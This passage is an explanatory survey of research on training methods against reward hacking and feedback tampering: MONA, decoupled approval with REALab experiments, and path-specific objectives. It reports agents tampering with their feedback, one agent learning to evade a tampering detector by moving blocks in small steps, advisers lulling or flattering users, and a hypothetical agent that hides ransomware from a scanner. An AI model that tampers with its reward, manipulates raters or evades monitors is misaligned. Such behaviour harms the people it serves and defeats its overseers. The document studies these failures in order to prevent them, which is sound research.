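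One of the classifiers had also learned from examples what hacking looks like, an advantage that real overseers may lack. MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognize the hack. A harder test would train the judge without any examples of camera-blocking and give the agent the full million steps to find the judge's mistakes.

### The case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made the opposing case in his 2020 essay "Arguments against myopic training". Farquhar and colleagues cite the essay for its doubts about the value of myopic optimization. Much of the debate is about whether myopic training offers anything that a well-chosen long-term reward would not.

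On paper, a long-term reward can always do the same job. Take any approval function M, which gives a score to each action in each state, and define a reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. An agent that maximizes the long-term sum of R will choose the same actions as a myopic agent that maximizes M. The subtracted term cancels the best score available in the next step, so only the score for the current action affects the choice.

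In the adviser example, let M be the MONA score in round one and the user's rating in round two, with γ = 1. The equivalent reward is 5 − 5 = 0 for informing, 2 + 4 − 9 = −3 for asking and 4 − 9 = −5 for lulling. Adding the second-round ratings gives totals of 5, 6 and 4, so asking is the best policy, as it was under MONA. But to give lulling a reward of −5, the designer has to know in advance that a lulled user will give a rating of 9, which she doesn't need to know under MONA.

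A related reply is that a small error in a long-term reward can make a harmful plan the best one available, as when lulling earns a 9 that nobody intended, while a small error in approval would usually make a single action look slightly better or worse than it is. This is plausible if the overseer judges each action on its own merits, but less so if she makes the same mistake every time, because an agent could then assemble a harmful plan from steps that she wrongly approves one by one.

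The practical objection to myopic training is that it makes the overseer's job much harder. Suppose an agent sends an email on a company's behalf. Under ordinary RL, the overseer can wait for a reply before rewarding the agent, and training will pass some of the credit back to the email. Under MONA, she has to decide at once whether the email was good. If she waits for the reply before approving it, the score depends on outcomes again. An agent could then take several steps that mislead her about how well things have gone, and she would approve all of them in retrospect. A version of this happened in the experiment with the frozen decision-maker, where outcomes influenced the approval and the hack returned.

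Defenders of myopic training answer that somebody has to predict an action's long-term effects, since nobody can wait decades to grade it, and that it is safer for a trusted overseer to do this than the agent. AI tools might help the overseer by breaking a decision into smaller questions or presenting arguments on both sides. This answer depends on the overseer, with her tools, being a better judge than the agent she is training. If she can approve of a strategy only by estimating its outcome and how people will rate it, she is doing the agent's long-term planning for it, probably less well.

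But people can also judge an action without forecasting its effect on later ratings. An overseer can mark down the lulling answer because it is evasive, or a booking assistant's false claim because it is a lie. Myopic approval works best against manipulation like this, which a competent judge would object to on sight. It works less well when each message looks acceptable and the harm comes from their cumulative effect. In that case, MONA removes the reward for planning the sequence, but the overseer's feedback wouldn't discourage the sequence if it arose for another reason.

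Both sides of the debate largely agree that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic thinking. When approval depends on long-term effects, a model can earn more approval by predicting those effects well, so training may produce a system that reasons far ahead. MONA controls which consequences earn reward, but it doesn't determine how the trained model will use its ability to foresee other consequences. Outer training loops that select among myopically trained systems could also reintroduce long-term optimization.

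### When a shorter horizon makes influence worse

Pure myopia, with no approval term, can create incentives that a longer horizon would remove. Carroll and colleagues identify three competing effects of horizon length on an AI system's incentive to influence people.

Two effects favour a short horizon. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since training can't find a ten-step plan if the agent optimizes over only five steps. It also gives influence, such as turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, more time to increase the agent's reward.

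The third effect favours a long horizon. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show a user clickbait, which raises her engagement now but leaves her disillusioned with its recommendations. At a horizon of one step, clickbait is always the best choice. A recommender that looks further ahead accounts for the engagement it would lose later and avoids clickbait. They say this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

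The adviser's flattering answer can work the same way. Suppose the user rates it 7, then realizes that it was empty and rates the next answer 2. Flattery earns a total of 9 over the two rounds, while informing her earns 10, so an adviser that maximizes total return informs her, but a myopic one flatters her. Shortening the horizon would protect this user from being lulled, but it would also expose her to flattery.

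Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence. MONA partly addresses this, because an overseer who expects the flattery to backfire can subtract the 3 points it will lose in round two, when the rating drops from 5 to 2. That leaves flattery at 4, below informing at 5. But the overseer has to foresee the user's disappointment, whereas a long-horizon agent would learn about it from the user's next rating. Because MONA doesn't train the agent on later ratings, the agent has no incentive to manipulate them but also can't learn from them.

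A designer can also choose a horizon in between. In M-step myopia, as Farquhar and colleagues call it, the agent optimizes over the next M steps and relies on approval for everything after that. Unlike a discount factor, this cuts off sharply. The safe value of M depends on the length of the shortest hack. When Farquhar and colleagues changed Camera Dropbox so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could look further ahead without cheating. In a real application, nobody would know the length of the shortest hack, so the designer would have to guess conservatively. For the adviser, lulling returns with a horizon of just two steps.

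The size of each step also matters. For a chatbot, a natural step is one reply, but a long reply can contain a whole persuasive strategy. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable damage on its own. They acknowledge that this could severely restrict a system with far more than human ability, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

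### What the overseer cannot foresee

MONA's main drawback is that agents can miss good strategies that no overseer would have predicted. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because its value surprised people. In Go, this limitation would bring no benefit, since the rules define winning exactly and there is no flawed reward to exploit. But when people's reactions supply the reward, a surprising strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may manipulate them, and an overseer often can't tell which.

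The agent can do better than the overseer could herself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next step onward, MONA produces a policy that earns at least as much expected reward as the expert's. Imitation could at best match the expert, but MONA can improve on her by choosing the action at each step that would be best if she took over afterwards.

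For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to rely first on better monitoring for reward hacking rather than MONA. They suggest considering MONA where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They are concerned about more capable agents that train against their own monitors. In their example, an agent rewarded for making money discovers that it can send ransomware, and its developers respond by penalizing any malicious code that a scanner detects. With ordinary RL, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, whereas MONA would give no extra reward for compression unless the overseer saw some benefit in it.

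No laboratory appears to have reported training a production model with MONA by October 2026. The nearest common practice is RLHF on single replies, which Carroll and colleagues list among the methods that resemble a myopic objective. It shares MONA's short horizon, but raters usually compare finished answers, and developers may not ask them to consider how an answer will affect the user later. Training on whole conversations or long tasks is less like MONA because it passes later rewards back to earlier steps.

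## Collecting approval on actions that were not taken

Myopic training stops the adviser from getting credit for a lulled user's later ratings. It doesn't help if an answer lulls the user quickly enough to raise its own rating, because training then rewards the answer for corrupting its own feedback.

Uesato and colleagues study this problem, which they call tampering. It means changing the process that produces the feedback instead of doing the task. They give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is and trains on her answers. The assistant could learn to make her rate it more generously, or to change her preferences to simpler ones that are easier to meet.

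Their remedy, decoupled approval, asks for approval of an action the agent may not have taken. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor to judge the second, and training uses only that judgement. If the first action corrupts her judgement, any benefit goes to the second.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues explain decoupling by comparing it with an impractical scheme in which the agent describes each action to the supervisor and waits for her score before acting. The action can't corrupt its own score, because it hasn't happened yet. Decoupling is meant to give similar protection without making the agent wait. In a forum post sharing drafts of this work, they describe the method as closely related to Christiano's approval-directed agents and to counterfactual oracles, question-answering systems trained only on answers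 their supervisors never saw.

### A decision process with corruptible feedback

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes a reward function that the agent cannot touch. Uesato and colleagues replace it with a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process, which separates the supervisor's real judgement from the number that reaches the agent. Each step has four parts:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and submits a query k.
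2. The supervisor's true feedback on the query is δ(s, k).
3. The action leads to a new state s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function.

The true feedback depends on the state before the action, while the corruption depends on the state after it. With approval feedback, each query k is a possible action, and the feedback δ(s, k) is higher for actions the supervisor prefers given their long-term consequences. Because approval already accounts for those consequences, the agent optimizes it myopically, with γ = 0. In coupled training, the query is always the action taken, so k = a.

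No algorithm can learn from feedback that is corrupted in arbitrary ways. If the recorded number is always 9, for example, it contains no information about the task. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption is additive and query-independent:

c(s′, k, δ(s, k)) = δ(s, k) + b(s′).

Here b(s′) is a bonus that depends on the state the action led to, but not on the query. A button that adds 10 to every score would fit this assumption. Under coupled training, the best policy maximizes δ(s, a) plus the expected bonus from taking a, so it can choose a bad action if the bonus is large enough.

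In a one-round version of the adviser example, informing the user deserves a rating of 5 and lulling her deserves a 4. But lulling her makes her uncritical before she submits a rating, and that adds 4 to whatever rating she gives.

| Action taken | Action she rates | True rating | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Inform | 5 | 5 |
| Inform | Lull | 4 | 4 |
| Lull | Inform | 5 | 9 |
| Lull | Lull | 4 | 8 |

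Coupled training uses only the first and last rows, so it compares 5 with 8 and the adviser learns to lull. Decoupled training uses all four rows. If the adviser currently lulls with probability p, the expected recorded rating is 5 + 4p for a query about informing and 4 + 4p for a query about lulling, so informing rates 1 point higher whatever p is.

### Why the bonus cancels

Uesato and colleagues give two algorithms that use this idea. Decoupled approval policy gradients (DA-PG) works on a policy π with adjustable parameters θ. After each step, it makes the update

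θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s),

where d is the recorded approval, α is a small step size and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the queried action more likely. High approval therefore moves the policy further toward the queried action than low approval does. The only change from an ordinary policy gradient is that k and a are separate draws.

To see what happens to the bonus, replace d with δ(s, k) + b(s′). The expected update, leaving out α, is

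E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The second term splits into a product because the bonus depends on the action taken, which is independent of the query. The last factor of that product is zero because the probabilities of all possible queries add up to 1, so a push that favours every action in proportion to its current probability changes nothing on average. Only the first term remains, which is the update the agent would have received without corruption.

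Suppose a single parameter controls the probability p that the adviser lulls. With probability p, the query is about lulling, and the update adds (1 − p) times the recorded rating to the parameter. With probability 1 − p, the query is about informing, and the update subtracts p times the recorded rating. The expected change toward lulling is therefore p(1 − p) times the rating for lulling minus the rating for informing. This is 3p(1 − p) in coupled training, which makes lulling more common, and −p(1 − p) in decoupled training, which makes it rarer.

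As with MONA, the supervisor doesn't have to recognize the bad behaviour, as long as she thinks, when her judgement is unaffected, that lulling her is slightly worse than informing her. The method gives the agent no reason to avoid tampering itself, so tampering can still happen by accident.

The bonus cancels only on average. Any single rating may or may not include it, and when it is much larger than the real differences between actions, training needs many ratings to detect those differences. The proof shows only that each expected update matches the uncorrupted one, not that a neural network trained this way will reach the best policy, which ordinary policy gradients don't guarantee either.

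Uesato and colleagues tested DA-PG and its coupled counterpart on 1,000 small, randomly generated decision problems in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned at least 80% of the true return of the agent that supplied the approval. DA-PG succeeded on all 1,000 problems, and its counterpart on 35%.

### The correction that Q-learning needs

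Decoupled approval Q-learning (DA-QL) estimates the approval of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Drawing the query separately is not enough for DA-QL, as a two-action example from the same paper shows. The desired action deserves an approval of 1 and the corrupting action deserves 0, but taking the corrupting action adds 10 to the recorded approval of whichever action is queried.

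Suppose the corrupting action has the higher estimate. The agent then usually takes that action and usually asks about it, so its estimate stays near 10. Occasionally the agent asks about the desired action and records 11, so that action's estimate slowly climbs until it is the higher one. The agent now usually takes the desired action, which removes the bonus, and usually asks about it too, so its estimate drops quickly toward 1. The corrupting action's estimate would also drop if the agent asked about that action more often, but it rarely does, so the estimate stays high and is soon the higher one again.

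The two draws are independent at any one moment but correlated over the whole of training, because both come from the same changing policy, and queries about the corrupting action are most common when the bonus is present. This is confounding, in which a common cause makes two things correlated although neither affects the other.

DA-QL corrects for this with importance sampling, which gives rare queries more weight. The step size for a query becomes

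α = α₀ / (M(s) · π(k | s)),

where α₀ is a constant, M(s) is the number of visits to the state so far and π(k | s) is the probability of asking about that action. An action that the agent asks about a tenth as often moves its estimate ten times as far when its turn comes. On average, every estimate then responds to the bonus at the same rate, and the bonus stops affecting their order. Uesato and colleagues prove that the differences between estimates converge to the true differences in approval, at least when the algorithm stores a separate estimate for every state and action.

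Each version of the two-action example was run 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, 98% of runs favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time. Without it, only 15% did, and no run of coupled Q-learning did. A designer could easily have missed this failure, because the uncorrected version also collects approval on an independently drawn action.

### Apples and movable blocks

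Uesato and colleagues tested the algorithms with neural networks in a simulated 3D world where agents can physically interfere with their own feedback. *REALab* (2020) introduces this platform as a way to study tampering without assuming that the feedback is secure. In the version they used, a register stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks. An agent can change the stored number by pushing or throwing a block. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all the readings that follow.

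In the main task, Unlock Door, an agent with a first-person view collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 sits behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to take the small ones first.

Approval came from a network rather than from people. The network had already learned the task with secure access to the true rewards, and it scored each queried action by how much better it was than the average action. The scores included no deliberate penalty for tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the true and recorded feedback ever differed by more than 10.

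| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving blocks, so its 6% rate shows roughly how often an agent disturbs them anyway. DA-PG matched that rate, but DA-QL didn't quite, perhaps because the importance-sampling correction works less well when a neural network produces the estimates.

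Most of the improvement over standard RL came before decoupling. Switching to coupled approval cut the tampering rate from 78% to 18% or 26%, and decoupling then cut it to 6% or 12%. But the first switch both shortened the horizon and replaced the rewards with detailed advice from a network that could already do the task, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from myopia alone.

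The coupled agents' behaviour fits the theory of myopia. They gathered apples as intended and didn't seek out registers, but when their route took them near one, they threw it to get a high reading and then went back to gathering apples. Uesato and colleagues point out that myopia may therefore be enough to prevent tampering when every chance to tamper lies far from a good agent's route. An adviser always has a chance to tamper, because every answer it gives reaches the person who rates it.

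Large steps weaken this protection, as they do in MONA. A supervisor would probably rather judge a robot's large actions, such as "go to the kitchen", than each small movement, but one large action can include many small ones, some of them tampering.

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling made no useful difference. The two coupled agents tampered in 1% of episodes, DA-PG in 1% and DA-QL in 3%. The coupled policy-gradient agent had a slightly higher return than DA-PG, 14.4 against 13.7. For this task, the researchers had trained the approver to avoid tampering, using privileged access to both the true and the recorded rewards. Coupled approval may therefore be good enough when the approver can recognize tampering and give it low approval, but decoupling was designed for cases where the approver can't.

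These experiments date from 2020, and the figures average only two training runs per agent. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs, except for standard RL, where they varied by 20% across three runs. Each approval agent trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than any person could give feedback on. Uesato and colleagues note that other approval-based methods had learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, though none of those methods used decoupled feedback.

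### Training against a tampering detector

A more obvious solution is to train a detector and penalize the tampering it detects. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labeled examples of tampering and normal behaviour to estimate the probability of tampering. They subtracted this estimate from the agent's reward and ended the episode whenever it exceeded 0.5.

The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard RL agent that it hadn't been trained on. Adding it to the agent with secure rewards reduced tampering from 6% to 2% and hardly changed the return.

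But an agent trained against the detector with corruptible feedback tampered in 84% of episodes. The standard agent had moved one block to where it wanted it. The new agent spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. It learned this later in training than the standard agent learned to tamper, so a developer who stopped checking early might have concluded that the penalty had worked.

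Williams and colleagues' chatbot got past its filter in a similar way. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system, or combining the penalty with decoupling so that undetected tampering still earns no reward.

### When the bonus favours one answer

The guarantee depends on the corruption raising the recorded feedback for every query by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues say is too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails when some actions are self-aggrandizing, meaning that they raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves.

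Suppose lulling the user adds 4 points only when she is rating a lulling answer. A query about informing is then always worth 5. A query about lulling is worth 4 if the adviser informed her and 8 if it lulled her, so its expected rating is

4(1 − p) + 8p = 4 + 4p.

Lulling has a higher expected rating than informing when p exceeds 1/4. Training then makes lulling more common, which raises its expected rating further. When p is below 1/4, training makes lulling rarer, and its expected rating falls. An adviser that starts by choosing at random, with p = 1/2, would therefore learn to lull. One that starts at p = 1/10 would probably learn to inform, although a run of chance ratings could push p above 1/4.

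Decoupling still helps in this case, since coupled training would favour lulling at any p. Uesato and colleagues suspect their guarantee could extend to cases like this if self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough at every step. They say the assumption doesn't strictly hold in REALab either, though decoupling worked there. However, moving a block gives an agent no obvious way to raise the scores of only certain queries, so Unlock Door is a weak test of this problem.

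How rare manipulative answers must be depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of B points, lulling wins when 4 + Bp is greater than 5, or when p is greater than 1/B. A bonus of 40 would lower the threshold from 25% to 2.5%. Decoupling would therefore protect people from a system that is better at influencing them only if that system started with fewer manipulative answers.

Rating scales with a maximum also violate the assumption, but do less harm. If a lulled user gives everything a 9, her ratings don't distinguish better answers from worse ones. The expected ratings are then 5 + 4p for informing and 4 + 5p for lulling, so informing leads by 1 − p. Training still favors informing, but progresses more slowly the more often the adviser lulls her.

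Whether the assumption is reasonable for people depends on which part of the human state the system changes. A good mood might raise all of a user's ratings by about the same amount, but a change in her tastes or beliefs usually won't. When Carroll and colleagues' hypothetical system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he gives higher ratings to conspiracy content in particular. The change is also permanent, so he will approve of such content whatever the system has just shown him. Drawing the query independently can't correct for this, because the corruption comes from actions the system took long before.

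The assistant in Uesato and colleagues' opening example could go wrong by making its user generous with all her ratings or by giving her simpler tastes. Decoupled approval removes the benefit of making her generous, but it may not remove the benefit of simplifying her tastes, because simpler tastes raise her ratings only for the answers that suit them.

Decoupling also doesn't prevent feedback gaming, in which a system exploits the way people already rate. A user who likes flattery will approve of a flattering answer whether or not she has just received one.

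### Judging what never happened

Decoupled approval is also demanding for the supervisor. The theory assumes that she judges actions accurately, including their later effects. But the agent usually takes a different action from the one she is judging, so she usually doesn't see what the judged action would have led to. A user who has tried the adviser's answer knows whether it solved her problem, but she would have to judge a different answer, and training would not use what she learned from the first.

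Even the approver in REALab wasn't ideal, because it scored each action as if the agent would act optimally from then on, which a half-trained agent won't do. For example, walking along a ledge may be the best route for an expert but too risky for a beginner. Uesato and colleagues say that approval should ideally reflect what the current agent would do next, but a supervisor would then have to revise her standards throughout training, which people may find unnatural.

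Heath concluded from the short MONA runs that the main unsolved problem was getting agents to do the task well under safe oversight. Decoupled approval depends on good judgements at least as much as MONA does, and makes them harder to give.

A designer could instead use a learned human model to rate the action that the agent didn't take. This would take few resources, and the model could rate every possible answer instead of one. But like the click predictor that Everitt and colleagues proposed, the model would have to leave out the effect of the adviser's answers on the user.

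The method has one advantage over asking such a model. Nobody needs to know how lulling works or how much it inflates ratings, because independent sampling removes the effect. The method can be seen as a simple path-specific objective, since it stops counting an action's effect on the person judging it.

Imitation learning also avoids rewarding tampering, since the agent copies a demonstrator instead of maximizing a score. But in REALab, agents often bumped a register's block by accident, which shifted every later reading in the episode. This only added noise to approval feedback, but in imitation learning the reading was a code number for the demonstrator's action, so the shift made the agent copy the wrong action. The imitation agent's return fell to about a half or a quarter of its level with secure feedback, depending on the method. The researchers attribute the drop mostly to the design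 of the registers.

### Language models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of decoupled approval on a language model. The closest evidence is the loan experiment with a frozen decision-maker, an arrangement that Farquhar and colleagues call conceptually related to decoupled approval. The arrangement failed to prevent hacking, but the approval was for the summary the agent had actually written, so the experiment didn't test independent sampling.

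It does point to a difficulty that REALab didn't have. There, an agent can ask about throwing a block without throwing it. But a user normally has to read a lulling answer to rate it, and reading it may be enough to lull her. The answer then gets its 4-point bonus every time she rates it, whether or not the adviser gave it to her as its real answer. The comparison is again 8 against 5, and making lulling rarer doesn't help.

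Decoupling is therefore more promising for actions that cause harm when an agent carries them out, such as altering a log of user complaints, than for text that causes harm when someone reads it. The supervisor could read a neutral description of the answer instead, but she would then depend on whoever wrote the description. A separate rater would be unaffected by what the adviser had told the user, but would still have to read the answer to rate it.

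Simulated users like those of Williams and colleagues would allow a direct test. One chatbot could train on ratings of the reply it gave, and another on ratings of a second, independently drawn reply. Researchers could then vary whether a manipulated user rates every reply higher or only manipulative ones, and whether she can rate a manipulative reply without being influenced by it.

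## Planning as if the person could not be changed

Decoupled approval stops an agent from gaining by making a person more generous with every rating, but not from gaining by changing her tastes. The designer of a planner can instead alter the model it uses to compare plans. If the person stays the same in that model whatever the planner does, no plan can score higher by changing her.

### Freezing the preferences that do the scoring

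Everitt and colleagues proposed a simple case, a recommender that earns reward for the clicks that a separately trained preference model predicts. Koen Holtman, who has designed similar agents, gives an example of the recommender's effect in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), an online post that criticizes the idea.

In Holtman's example, a recommender suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves the site the first time she doesn't click. She has a 50% chance of clicking on a post about cats. She has a 40% chance of clicking on a first post about pandas, but if she does, she becomes so fond of pandas that she clicks on every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore earn 0.4 × 5 = 2 expected clicks, while five cat posts earn about 0.97. A recommender that predicts her real clicks shows pandas. One that predicts her clicks as if her tastes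 never changed gives every panda post a 40% chance, for a total of about 0.66 expected clicks, so it shows cats.

It is hard to model the user as she was at the start. Holtman points out that real sites have to pool clicks from many people, most of whom have already seen many posts. Learning from only one post per user would keep out the influence of earlier posts, but it would discard most of the data and probably make the recommendations much worse.

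Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a similar design for an agent whose reward function can change while it works. Let θₜ be the reward function in force at time t and Sₜ the state of the world. An ordinary agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; θₜ), so it can gain by changing later values of θ. Under current-reward-function optimization, an agent deciding at time k instead maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; θₖ), which means it judges all future states by the reward function it has at time k.

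At the next step, though, the agent will judge the future by whatever reward function it has then. How it responds to a coming change depends on whether its plans account for this. In a small grid world, an agent earns reward for moving objects to a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and is corrected only if the agent passes the user. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

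| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximizes whatever reward it will receive | It switches both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds |
| It uses the current reward function and foresees that a new one would redirect its later actions | It avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It uses the current reward function and plans as if that function would guide all its later actions | It doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it collects diamonds |

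If an adviser judged everything by its user's present preferences but predicted that it would later serve her new ones, it would have a similar reason to stop her from changing her mind. So besides freezing the preferences it judges by, the planner has to ignore how a change in the user's preferences would affect its own later behaviour.

Even then, the result requires that the reward depend only on the state of the world and that the reward function not affect that state. A piece of code on the agent's computer might meet the second condition, but a person's preferences don't, because they affect what she buys, whom she talks to and what she asks next.

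### Ignoring effects through one channel

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalized an idea of Chris Olah's that drops this second assumption. Let A be the agent's action, C the outcome it cares about and B something that the action affects and that in turn affects C. The agent should choose A for its effect on C while ignoring whatever happens through B. If d is the agent's present behaviour, in the form of probabilities for each action, then an alternative d′ scores

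v(d′) = E[U(C)],

where an action drawn from d determines B, and a separate action drawn from d′ determines everything else about C. The behaviour d is optimal if no alternative scores higher while B is still produced by d.

In the two-round adviser example, let B be the user's state in round two, and suppose the adviser lulls her with probability p. Her expected second rating is 5(1 − p) + 9p = 5 + 4p, whichever first answer the adviser considers. The score is 10 + 4p for informing her and 9 + 4p for lulling her, so the adviser informs her. Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues published four years later, uses a similar pair of independent draws.

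The rule can produce strange behaviour when the ignored channel matters a great deal. In one of Taylor's examples, a paperclip-making AI gets 10 points for making 10 paperclips if nobody presses its shutdown button, or for shutting down immediately if somebody does. Making paperclips causes people to press the button, and shutting down leaves them no reason to. Whichever the AI does, the other action would have scored 10 with the button in the same state, so neither choice is stable. Nor is it stable for the AI to press the button itself or destroy it. The only stable behaviour is a coin flip between making paperclips and shutting down. Under the rule this is worth 5 points, but the AI actually gets 0 every time, because the button is always in the wrong state for the action it took.

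A commenter on Taylor's post found another problem. Suppose the AI sees a coin land before it acts, and people press the button if the coin lands heads. The AI should prepare for shutdown after heads. But under the rule, the AI treats the button as independent of the coin, so it ignores the coin and always prepares for whichever case offers more utility. An adviser with this flaw would ignore signs that its user was about to lose patience.

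### Delicate state and the path-specific objective

In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues extend this approach to plans with many steps, in which the person and the rest of the world keep influencing each other. They divide the world into a robust state S and a delicate state Z. A delicate state is subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence can easily harm it. Their main example is a person's political beliefs.

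They list several reasons why a state might be subtle. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, as with political beliefs, or designers may not be trusted to write the ranking down. A reward may be unenforceable if the agent can rewrite the reward function, or illegal if it is given for moving a market price. A designer may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

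Leaving Z out of the reward function isn't enough, because Z can still affect the reward indirectly, as opinions affect clicks. The path-specific objective removes the gain from changing Z by cutting every arrow in the causal diagram that leads into Z from the agent's action, whether directly or through S. The score for an action a becomes

score(a) = E[U(a, π, Z_ā)].

Here U is the total reward, π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, ā is a default action, and Z_ā is the course the delicate state would have taken if the agent had chosen ā. The strict definition subtracts the expected reward of the default action, but that term is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect the choice. After the cut, no path leads from the action through Z to the reward, so by the graphical test the agent has no control incentive over Z.

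In the adviser example, Z is the user's mood and the default is to inform her. The table also includes the clarifying question from the discussion of MONA. She finds the question tiresome, but it lets the adviser give a better second answer.

| First-round action | Rating, round one | Rating, round two, with her mood as informing would leave it | Score | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
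| Lull | 4 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Ask | 2 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

Lulling now scores 4 + 5 = 9, which is less than the 10 for informing. Asking the question keeps its full value because the benefit comes from what the adviser learns, not from the user's mood. MONA also led the adviser to ask, but it needed an overseer who could foresee the benefit. A path-specific planner can find the benefit itself because it still looks ahead along every path that doesn't go through the delicate state.

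### Which version of the person to plan for

The designer has to supply Z_ā, the person as she would have been. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

| Method | The person's assumed future | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | How she would change if a trusted default policy dealt with her | A simulation of her and her surroundings under that policy |
| State baseline | How she would change according to a rule, such as moods returning to normal overnight | Knowledge of how people like her usually change |
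| Fixed state | She stays as she is | A record of her present state |

The policy baseline is the most principled of the three, and the others are approximations for when nobody can simulate the person well enough. Under all three, the assumed future must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is considering. If it does, the objective becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

A bad default can do harm without giving the agent any incentive to change the person. Suppose lulling the user gives her a taste for soothing answers, so that she rates them 8 instead of 4. If lulling is the default action, the planner assumes she already has this taste and prepares soothing answers for her. It gains nothing by giving her the taste, but she doesn't actually have it, so she rates those answers 4.

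Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier designs can be read as choices of baseline. The frozen preference model and current-reward-function optimization both use a fixed state as the baseline. Decoupled approval uses a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's own, sampled a second time. Another is the counterfactual reward function in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent optimizes the reward function its user would have given it if it had followed a safe policy.

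That agent could ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. It also still has an incentive to find out what the user would have wanted. This is usually welcome, since it means using the human model for inference, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that it could lead an agent to interrogate people forcefully.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river, and the person's position is the delicate state.

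| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the episode ends | Reward 1, and the episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short path for 10 points. Under a path-specific objective with a fixed state, the planner assumes that the person will stay on the path whatever the planner does, so barging appears useless and it takes the long path for 1 point. If the designers had subtracted 11 points for barging, the ordinary agent would have earned −1 and the path-specific agent still 1. The designers could easily add this penalty here, but by assumption they can't for a delicate state, because they don't know what to penalize.

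The researchers also tried an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time. When it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it plans again from the new situation and takes the short path. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 after the hypothetical penalty for barging. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since an agent should respond to changes it didn't plan.

The same flexibility is less reassuring when applied to people's preferences. Suppose a recommender accidentally shows Bob, from the conspiracy example, a video that turns him into a conspiracy theorist. A planner that takes his present state as fixed would not have planned this. But from the next step on, it would plan for someone who rates conspiracy videos at +100, and would show him more of them.

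### Slower drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the objective in a simulated recommender system that Krueger and colleagues had built. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A population of small neural networks recommends articles, and each network earns a point per click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and every user becomes more interested in the kinds of article the network shows her. The networks learn to predict clicks by gradient descent, and every 10 steps copies of the best networks replace the worst.

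The bad incentive comes from copying, because a network that has made its users more predictable scores better and so is copied more often. The researchers therefore changed the score used to decide which networks to copy. They treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, since a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. The fixed-state version scored each network as if users still had their original preferences. The policy baseline used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and the state baseline assumed that each user's favourite topic grew slightly more attractive at every step.

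Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, an earlier remedy from Krueger and colleagues, slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end.

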